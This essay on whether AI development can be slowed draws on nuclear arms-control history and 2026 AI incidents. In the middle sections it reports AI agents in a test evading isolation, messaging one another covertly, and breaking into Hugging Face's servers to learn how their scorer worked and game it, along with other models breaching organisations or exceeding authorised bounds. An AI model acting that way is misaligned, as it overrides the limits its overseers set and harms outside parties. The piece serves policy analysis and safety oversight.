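Some physicists tried to prevent the atomic bomb. In the late 1930s Leó Szilárd urged colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret. Katja Grace's 2015 study of Szilárd found that his success was limited or ambiguous at best, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, conclude that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

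The limits that governments accepted were much narrower, and the first was partly a result of public fear of fallout. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15. Fallout hit inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, whose radio operator died that September. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against hydrogen bombs, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. American campaigners later drew attention to strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout that was building up in children's teeth.

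The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and within two months exploded the largest bomb in history, at about 50 megatons.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could detect most such tests from abroad, but a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year to settle doubtful cases and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, so the negotiators left underground tests out. Protests against testing contributed to the treaty, as did the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had frightened the American and Soviet governments.

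The treaty worked well as a limit on fallout, although France and China didn't sign it and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. It did very little to limit arsenals. About two-thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after 1963, nearly all of them underground. The American stockpile grew from about 28,000 warheads in 1963 to about 31,000 in 1967, and the Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 to about 40,000 by 1986. The treaty may even have made it harder to limit the weapons, because the protests faded once the fallout did. Something similar could happen with AI if a law stopped the harms that people notice but left companies free to build more capable systems.

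In a 1974 treaty, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries agreed to observe the limit from 1976, but the treaty entered into force only in December 1990, largely because of a long argument over how to measure the explosions. American experts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site carried those waves more efficiently than the rock in Nevada, so some early estimates were too high and contributed to accusations of cheating. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's site, and a detailed agreement on verification followed.

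The 150-kiloton limit applied to tests, and designers still built larger weapons. The American W88 warhead, which entered service around 1990, has an estimated yield of about 475 kilotons. Its designers could test its components and reduced-yield versions, then calculate how the full weapon would perform. Very large bombs were also becoming less useful as missiles became more accurate. A limit on AI training compute could fail in the same way if companies learned to get more capability from each unit of compute.

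### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, proposed a freeze in which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the main missiles and aircraft that carried them. Unlike the test bans, this would have stopped the arms race directly, and people could understand it without knowing anything about warheads. On 12 June 1982 up to a million people demonstrated in New York. That year the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in nine, with about 60% of the total vote.

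The freeze did less well in Congress. The House of Representatives rejected it by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982. After the midterm elections, the House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 to 149 in May 1983, with an amendment that would end the freeze if the two countries didn't agree on reductions. Three weeks later, the House voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that October by 58 votes to 40.

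Historians disagree about whether the campaign changed policy anyway. Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit for Ronald Reagan's turn towards arms control. Reagan opened talks on reducing long-range weapons in 1982, when the campaign was near its peak, and in 1987 signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Beth Fischer places the turning point in late 1983 and early 1984, after a NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet leaders, and gives more weight to Reagan's own fear of nuclear war. Others emphasise Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, or argue that Reagan's military build-up forced the Soviet Union to negotiate.

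These explanations are partly compatible. The campaign probably made it politically risky for Reagan to appear uninterested in arms control, but it couldn't produce a Soviet leader willing to make large concessions. The campaign also shows that a large majority can achieve little on an issue like this. Around 70% of Americans supported a freeze in polls of the time, about the same share as now think AI is advancing too quickly, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union adopted one.

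### Why some of the limits held

Scientists probably observed the recombinant DNA halt because it required little sacrifice. Relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, nearly all relied on public money, and a delay of some months threatened their prestige more than their income. Leading scientists also supported the halt, so anyone who broke it risked the disapproval of future grant reviewers. As commercial interest grew and fears of an accident faded, some of those leading scientists came to favour voluntary rules.

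Nuclear testing involved even fewer actors, but each had much more to lose. Governments accepted limits mainly where they could check compliance from a distance and keep improving their weapons by other means. The proposed nuclear freeze met neither condition, because it would have stopped weapons improvement and required inspectors to count weapons and watch factories. Scientists also disagreed about testing. In the 1950s, the chemist Linus Pauling led thousands of them in petitioning against it, while Edward Teller and others at the weapons laboratories argued that it had to continue.

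The number of actors is reasonably favourable to limiting AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects frontier regulation to concern only 5–10 very large companies. He notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. That makes chips a plausible input to check, although his case is weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites reduce the need for huge data centres. Several works in Hatz's review reach a similar view of hardware, and Baker (2023) argues that checking AI agreements might become no harder than verifying nuclear arms control.

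AI companies would lose much more from restraint than biologists did in 1974. The biologists could do other experiments for a few months, but a frontier AI company that stops training may lose customers, investors and its lead. But Amodei and OpenAI have called for limits, which gives the idea some support inside the industry, whereas few weapons designers supported the nuclear freeze campaign.

### From warning shots to treaties

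The nuclear accidents that AI researchers often compare to a warning shot led to very different international responses. Three Mile Island produced no treaty, since it harmed nobody abroad and exposed problems that American regulators could fix themselves. After Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe, governments agreed on two conventions within five months. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft them, and the Soviet Union was a member. Fukushima had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan.

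Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Researchers had proposed in 1974 how the chemicals could cause this damage, and the UN's environment programme had spent years working towards an agreement. The chemical company DuPont had moved from opposing regulation to supporting it, as substitutes became commercially attractive. COVID-19 was far more destructive, but governments needed more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. They adopted it in 2025 without the United States and gave nobody direct power to enforce it.

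These cases suggest that a treaty is more likely when the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, an international body already exists, governments' interests align and a remedy is available. All of these conditions were in place for ozone by 1987. For AI, the clarity of the cause would depend on the incident, and no international body has a combination of expertise and membership comparable to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

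The content of the agreements matters more for a cap than their number. The Chernobyl conventions required countries to report accidents and help one another, but neither limited reactors. Only the Montreal Protocol made countries stop producing something, and replacements were on the way at the time. A serious AI accident could similarly lead quickly to a treaty on incident reporting, which might be valuable but wouldn't slow AI development.

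### The cases that people remember

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), AI Impacts founder Katja Grace disputes the idea that people always build a technology if it is valuable enough. She lists technologies that societies have slowed or declined to pursue, including human cloning, geoengineering and some medical research. In one case, American regulations effectively blocked human trials of a vaccine against group A streptococcus from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the bacterium kills roughly half a million people a year. This is good evidence that restraint can last for decades without a treaty or a mass movement. But some of these technologies had uncertain benefits or few customers, and none offered the immediate revenue or military advantage that advanced AI does.

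A list like Grace's shows that restraint is possible, but not how often people tried to restrain a technology and failed. Failures are harder to find than famous successes because most ignored warnings leave little trace. Suppose 20 of 200 serious warnings about new technologies had led to restraint, a success rate of 10%. If historians remembered 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures, they would know of 16 successes and 18 failures, and the success rate would appear to be 47%. These numbers are invented, but a bias of this size seems plausible because the same few cases, especially Asilomar, appear in so many discussions of AI.

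A less famous pause involved leaded petrol. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that was making the additive, and several cities and states banned the fuel. The manufacturer suspended sales in May 1925 while a committee appointed by the Surgeon General investigated. In January 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban but recommended further study, and sales resumed. Despite visible deaths with a clear cause, a voluntary halt and an official review, Americans kept burning leaded petrol in their cars for another half-century.

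The bias can also run the other way, because people remember ignored warnings that came true, as with lead, more readily than warnings that turned out to be wrong. They also forget restraint that worked quietly, such as a company's decision not to develop a product. Hatz adds that researchers using nuclear history have only one such history to learn from, a problem that a longer list of cases wouldn't solve. They can't check whether governments would have signed a test ban if the Castle Bravo test had never happened.

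## Could accidents with AI systems bring a slowdown?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers. Within two months of the accident, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work. The accident had no victims like those of the Castle Bravo nuclear test, which alarmed people partly because its fallout reached islanders and a fishing crew who had no part in it.

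### What makes a warning effective

People who want to halt frontier AI development have tried to work out which accidents would change policy. Like the five conditions, their list includes visible harm, blame and a ready remedy, but it adds three requirements. The accident has to happen early enough to leave time for a response. It has to surprise people, because an event everyone expected changes few minds. It also has to turn people against further development rather than make them ask for more of it.

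Surprise wears off. If break-ins by AI agents become slightly more serious every few months, no single one may feel like a turning point.

A shocking event can also speed development up, even when the other conditions for a slowdown are in place. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 shocked Americans, and scientists had already been asking for more research money for years. Congress passed a large education act within a year, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. Sputnik was a very effective warning, but it led the United States to speed up. An AI accident could do the same if people concluded they needed better AI to defend themselves.

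*Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI disaster may not turn people against building superintelligence, because a system they can still switch off afterwards is probably much weaker than a superintelligence. Developers could even blame the disaster on the system's stupidity and offer a smarter model as the remedy. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, developers could argue that the world urgently needed better AI for pandemic defence.

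The page also argues that COVID-19 should have led governments to ban the riskiest gain-of-function research, whatever the origin of the virus. The United States suspended federal funding for such research in 2025, which makes this example less clear-cut, though that was five years after the pandemic began. In the page's other example, by contrast, American officials who already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government used the September 11 attacks to do it, although Iraq was largely unconnected to them. A minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough people in government already wanted one.

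### The case against waiting for disasters

Some campaigners for a pause think their allies rely too much on warning shots. They find it callous to hope for a disaster, and they doubt that people would understand one. Suppose an AI system that runs intensive-care machines lets several thousand patients die to reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and one patient's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the common cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some commentators are arguing about end-of-life care. People would recognise the deaths as a warning about AI only if somebody had already explained what to look for and what to do next, so campaigners would have to do the same slow work of persuasion whether or not a disaster was coming.

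The hospital story is convincing for scattered harms, but it depends on the cause being very hard to find. When an accident starts inside an AI company, the company has records of what its agents did, so the cause can become clear within weeks.

One reply is that disasters do create sudden chances to change policy, so campaigners should prepare for these as well as for gradual persuasion. For example, they could keep draft laws ready and avoid using up their credibility too early. This reply mostly amends the original argument, since both sides want the groundwork done beforehand.

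A stronger reply is that accidents are mainly useful to engineers. Aviation became safe because investigators studied crashes, and theory couldn't have replaced that experience. If AI is similar, a pause "until it is safe" might never end, because researchers would lack the failures they need to learn from. *Will there be warning shots?* disputes the comparison. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable cause and change the design. The page argues that AI developers instead train bad behaviour away until it is rare, without finding out why it arose.

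Some people worry more that the public would overreact. People seem to tolerate deaths caused by human drivers better than those caused by self-driving cars, so the response to an AI accident could do more harm than the accident, as Japan's reactor shutdown may have done. These disagreements depend heavily on whether AI accidents will be small enough to survive and clear enough to learn from. The accident of July 2026 was small enough to survive, and outsiders could study part of it.

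### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets.

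Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored the test. They had worked out the answers they needed to submit, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores. Some agents refused to take part, while others recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

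Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to credentials and limited internal data. The incident didn't affect OpenAI's customer data or products. The losses were small compared with those from ordinary cybercrime, but no person had directed the attack. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation.

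Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI connected the incident to the test on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day. OpenAI first described the agents' message board at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Its full report and the outside investigation followed on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

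OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same type of test, but the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop it. In early July, the agents knocked out an internal service, which OpenAI rebuilt before resuming testing on 7 July. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

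As a warning shot, the break-in was sudden, early enough to act on, and clearly attributable, because OpenAI admitted that its own agents were responsible. But it was not very vivid. No public service stopped working, and people can't understand why the agents attacked unless they know how AI companies score their tests. It probably persuaded people who already followed AI safety much more than it persuaded everyone else.

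Other companies soon reported similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In early August Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system during a test. The office of Representative Ted Lieu notes in *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) that an independent testing company had misconfigured the test, and that American lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

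Three cases make it harder to blame one careless company, which helps to meet the second of the five conditions. However, "misconfigured test" is a reassuring explanation, because it suggests that configuring the next test correctly is enough to fix the problem.

### What the companies paused

OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack.

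On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a different model it was preparing for release, had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. The company also promised to slow Astra's development until safeguards were ready, as required by its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

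On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. If that hold was a response to the incident, it lasted at most 39 days, counting from the day OpenAI discovered its agents' role.

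OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company trained it on more than 100,000 specialised chips, in its largest training run to date. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap".

On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. These measures were much narrower than the training delay it announced in November.

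OpenAI's September pause was broader than its August one. It extended to other training and testing of its most capable models, and to any use of them that involved software tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI did not give a date, and it is unclear whether the pause had fully ended by December.

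On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

### Slower capability or better security?

The August pause was a deliberate slowdown in the strict sense. OpenAI could have kept training, and it acknowledged "delays to frontier research". But the slowdown was small and was meant to make the research environment more secure. OpenAI restarted the large run once it had improved network isolation, monitoring and alignment training, whereas a capability cap would have stayed in place after those improvements.

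Even the length of the delay is uncertain, because pausing one stage delays a release only if nothing else is holding it up. If a new model needs four more weeks of safety testing, a two-week break in training during those tests might not delay the release at all, but it could add the full two weeks if training would have finished last. OpenAI also moved staff to security work, which may have slowed other projects. The computing bill for the investigation was probably minor by comparison, since experts told Fortune it was between $4 million and $15 million.

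There is some evidence that the repairs worked. OpenAI used the July incident to build a new test of whether a model would exceed its authority when given a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its normal safeguards, while Astra never did. But this was OpenAI's own test, and it covered a type of failure the company had just spent weeks studying. The reported problems with GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that the improvement didn't reliably carry over to the next model. Researchers interviewed for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also doubted that better security controls alone would prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

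The September measures look more like a slowdown in capability. OpenAI withheld a newer model because of how it behaved, and stopped a wider range of work without setting an end date. But withholding a release doesn't by itself stop a company from using a model internally or training its successor. OpenAI had never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a limit on releases alone wouldn't have prevented the attack.

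### What caused the pauses?

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons for the August pause: the break-in and the evidence that Astra might reach the critical level. It adds that rapid progress in the company's own research had made better safeguards more urgent. OpenAI has an obvious motive to present the pause as its own responsible choice, but the decision about Astra fits the risk rules it had already published.

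OpenAI's conduct before and after 16 July offers a rough test of whether publicity mattered. In May and June, its agents were already communicating without permission and getting onto the internet, but no outside company had publicly reported an attack. OpenAI kept testing in June and resumed testing within days of the July outage. After Hugging Face publicly reported the attack and OpenAI traced it to its own agents, OpenAI shut down the test and later paused training.

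The two incidents differed in more than public exposure. The July attack was much more serious, and the leaders handling the earlier outage hadn't understood why the agents' message board mattered. OpenAI might well have stopped its tests even if it had discovered such an attack in private. Publicity probably had more influence on how much it disclosed and on its decision to invite outside investigators.

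The Preparedness Framework works as a private approval system for OpenAI. The company's managers could act without waiting for a new law, like the officials who kept Japanese reactors switched off, but they were regulating their own employer, which can also change the rules. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing AI development means giving companies enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. In *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Axios was less sure that such efforts would survive market pressure, and listed several senior safety staff who had recently left OpenAI.

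So the pauses are weak evidence that backlash can slow AI. They show that companies will accept some delay after a frightening failure, at least while the failure makes their work harder to control. Nobody has tested whether public pressure could make them stop after their engineers considered the problem fixed.

### Why near misses can reassure people

Some people may have become less worried about the break-in because the damage was limited, the agents had no malicious aim, and OpenAI soon reported a model that passed the relevant test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious, according to Fortune (2026). His description is more reassuring about the agent's motives than about control, because the agents still broke into dozens of servers.

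A near miss shows that one safeguard failed and that something else prevented a worse outcome. People can easily give too much weight to the second fact. Foam had broken off the Space Shuttle's fuel tank on many flights without causing a disaster, and NASA managers came to treat the problem as routine maintenance. In 2003 a piece of foam fatally damaged the shuttle *Columbia*.

Simple arithmetic shows how little a run of harmless incidents can prove. Suppose each incident had a one-in-seven chance of causing serious harm, and the incidents were independent. The chance that twenty in a row would cause none is

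(6/7)²⁰ ≈ 0.046,

or about 5%. That is unlikely, but not unlikely enough to rule out a risk that nobody would accept in an airliner. The earlier incidents also become a poorer guide as the models improve. Twenty harmless escapes by weaker agents don't establish what a stronger one would do.

Repetition also makes incidents less newsworthy. When several companies disclose break-ins within a few weeks, readers may conclude that the problem is serious, or that break-ins are a normal part of testing AI. A serious accident might therefore have less political effect if many minor ones came before it.

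### What incident reporting would add

Governments could learn more from near misses if companies had to report them. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) propose a national reporting system modelled on those for medicines and transport. They would make reporting mandatory for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary for lesser ones. They worry that a broader requirement would produce too many poor reports or lead companies to comply only superficially. A good system would also make the regulator less dependent on what developers choose to publish.

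Some rules for reporting AI incidents already exist, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares their deadlines. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for safety incidents. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

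The Hugging Face case shows why a short deadline may not be enough. OpenAI announced its involvement a day after discovering it, which would look prompt under any of these rules. But a report would probably have been most useful in late May or June, when the agents were already evading restrictions and nobody outside had noticed an attack. California's 24-hour rule would probably not have applied even in July, because the break-in didn't threaten anyone's life. To catch a case like this early, reporting rules would have to cover internal tests, unreleased models and failures that hadn't yet harmed an outsider.

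Investigators would also need better access. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues see more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they praised its openness. But it set the period they could examine, excluded the earlier training incidents and its own response, and kept the right to redact non-public information. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing. They stood by their conclusions, but admitted that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their editing decisions.

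METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the investigation wanted the law to require independent investigations of incidents above a certain severity, with the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash.

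Regular reports could draw political attention to AI accidents even if none was dramatic. A rising rate of break-ins per million agent runs would be harder to dismiss than one strange incident. A raw count would mislead, because companies use more agents every year and those that monitor them most carefully would find the most problems. Lawmakers could also require training to pause whenever the rate exceeded a set level, until investigators understood the cause.

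But reporting might make a slowdown less likely. Air-accident investigations made flying safer and helped the public accept it, and they didn't stop manufacturers from building larger and better aircraft. If AI reporting worked as well, companies could fix many dangerous faults before they caused a disaster. That would make AI much safer, but it could also make the public more confident about companies building the next model.

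## Could criminal or terrorist misuse bring a cap?

Nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, so people blamed the agents and the company running them. But when someone deliberately uses AI to rob a bank or make a weapon, police look for that person, and legislators ask how they got the tool and the materials. Those questions usually lead to restrictions on use. For a capability cap, people would also have to decide that the tool is too dangerous for anyone to build.

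### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The USA PATRIOT Act, which became law that October, made it a crime to possess a dangerous biological agent without a peaceful purpose. It also barred certain people, including convicted felons, from handling a list of pathogens and toxins known as select agents. Earlier rules had mainly covered laboratories that sent or received select agents, but a second law, in June 2002, required laboratories that held them to register with the government and their staff to pass FBI background checks.

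The new laws governed who could work with the pathogens and where, but did not cap the research itself. Meanwhile, the biodefence budget of the main federal institute for infectious disease rose from roughly $50 million in 2001 to more than $1.5 billion a few years later. Beatrice Dias and colleagues reported in the journal *PNAS* in 2010 that both the number of papers on anthrax and Ebola and the number of scientists writing them increased after 2002. But the research had become less efficient, with each paper costing two to five times as much grant money as before.

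The FBI concluded that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later said the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was the kind of expert that a screening system is designed to let in, and the research boom gave many more people the same access. The 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding did limit research, but it followed laboratory lapses rather than a deliberate attack.

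### Black October

Security experts began calling October 2026 "Black October" because there were so many serious hacking incidents. *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (The Business Times, 2026) says that Reuters surveyed 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance firms, and most reported large increases in breaches, many between 30% and 100%. On one day, the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. But two of the firms, Sophos and Huntress, saw no increase from the year before, and a third, Rapid7, handled 41% more incidents but about the same number of severe ones. The largest theft took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and *What happened in Black October?* (Wilson, 2026) reports that many people blamed North Korean hackers.

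Much of the alarm concerned two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites whose language is known. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI. Fixes came out on 21 October, and the National Security Agency told website owners to install them at once or go offline until they could, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84*. Banks, airlines and governments suspended services, and the disruption also affected Wikipedia and parts of the BBC, IBTimes UK reported in *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*. The internet company Cloudflare detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws.

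Criminals also misused ARTEX, a free program that a developer published in July for authorised security testing. ARTEX has no AI model of its own; it directs agents that run on other companies' models. The FBI warned on 13 November that some attackers using it went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and that it let people with little expertise attack many organisations at once. In South Korea, one attacker used ARTEX and Anthropic's Claude Code against several banks, exposing the personal data of about 67,000 people. Police there also arrested seven suspects over separate attacks on more than 90 organisations, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026).

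The direct responses to these attacks were arrests, security advice and emergency repairs, none of which limited what the next model could do. This may be partly because the attacks looked familiar. Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike told The Wall Street Journal that AI had made old paths of attack faster and easier to repeat but had not created new ones. That encourages people to treat the problem as more crime instead of a new danger.

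Counts of software flaws can also make the situation look worse than it is. Between January and mid-November 2026, companies and researchers disclosed about 100,000 flaws, and attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck in Head Topics' *Bank Regulators Probe JPMorgan Chase Outage as AI-Driven Patching Strains Systems* (2026). The true share is probably higher because some attacks go unnoticed, but the number of known flaws is rising partly because defenders are finding them.

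### Who or what caused the November outages?

Between 12 and 17 November, technical failures disrupted email, flights and banking in the United States. The worst was on 13 November, when the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for four and a half hours. That was the longest halt since the attacks of September 2001, according to the Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026).

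Many Americans suspected an attack, though the organisations gave much more ordinary explanations. In a survey of 1,050 likely voters for Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles*, 46% thought the failures were part of a coordinated cyberattack, 28% thought they were a coincidence and 26% weren't sure. False warnings of a national blackout spread online, and some people bought emergency supplies, as Al-Aqidi describes in *America's outages expose a crisis of trust*.

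| Date | Organisation | Cause given | Link to fixes for flaws found by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Old defect exposed by a network change | Microsoft denied any connection with AI |
| 13 November | FAA | Bad router installation | None found |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Unspecified technology failure | None reported |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug | Claimed by a senator's office, but absent from the bank's explanation |
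| 17 November | Apple | Internal update | None reported |
| 17 November | NSA | Routine maintenance | Confirmed by the director of national intelligence |

Mother Jones pointed out that only the NSA failure had an explicit, public link to AI. The agency's classified internal network broke down while it was installing a fix for a PHP flaw that researchers had found with AI. The evidence linking the bank outages to AI is weaker. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Fortune that badly installed fixes had caused those outages too (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). The Washington Sun reported that bank executives had said the same to members of Congress, but Reuters couldn't verify this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also seemed to accept the connection when he compared JPMorgan's trouble to the sore arm people get after a vaccine (Phillips, 2026, *Bessent Downplays Bank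 Outage Fears*).

Officials made the causes harder to follow. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on television that the failures were unrelated and that he was 98% certain they weren't a cyberattack. He also passed on an unnamed technology expert's theory that AI programs rewriting their own code had overwhelmed older systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026). The FAA's explanation changed several times in the first few days. In December its administrator told Congress that a technician had forced through a router installation on a faulty fibre-optic line, which flooded the network with messages, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

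T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times for its article *'It's not fine'* that so many failures in a few days were too improbable to be a coincidence. How improbable they were depends on how often large failures normally happen. If newsworthy outages occurred independently at an average of one a week, the chance of six or more in a given week would be about 0.06%, and the chance of at least one such week in a year would be about 3%. At an average of two a week, the yearly chance would be about 58%. Both averages are invented for illustration. People also start to notice and count smaller failures once they suspect a pattern. If the failures did share a cause, it could have been hurried security fixes rather than an attack.

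None of the three answers in the Rasmussen survey covers that possibility. Someone who blames a foreign attacker will probably want retaliation or stronger defences, neither of which requires a limit on American AI companies. The uncertainty also let people use the outages to argue for remedies they already supported, as Kingdon's framework would predict. Transportation officials cited the FAA failure to ask for more money to modernise air traffic control, a labour organiser argued that staff cuts had made systems more fragile, and Republican lawmakers demanded briefings.

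Warner came closest to arguing for a slowdown. He said AI was finding flaws so quickly that companies and agencies had to fix them all at once, on systems never built for that pace. But this argument fits the NSA failure much better than the grounded flights, which were what most people noticed. Campaigners who had used the ground stop as evidence for a cap would have looked careless three weeks later, when the FAA blamed a router.

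### Could AI help someone make a biological weapon?

Biological misuse could kill the most people. The best experimental evidence on novices is fairly reassuring but already dated. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus.

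Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. This is no evidence that AI helped, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

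The trial used models from mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory trial has used the much stronger models of 2026. Written tests had suggested a bigger effect than the trial found. In the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44% of practical questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. Doing the experiment apparently also takes manual skill and patience, which a model's correct answers don't provide.

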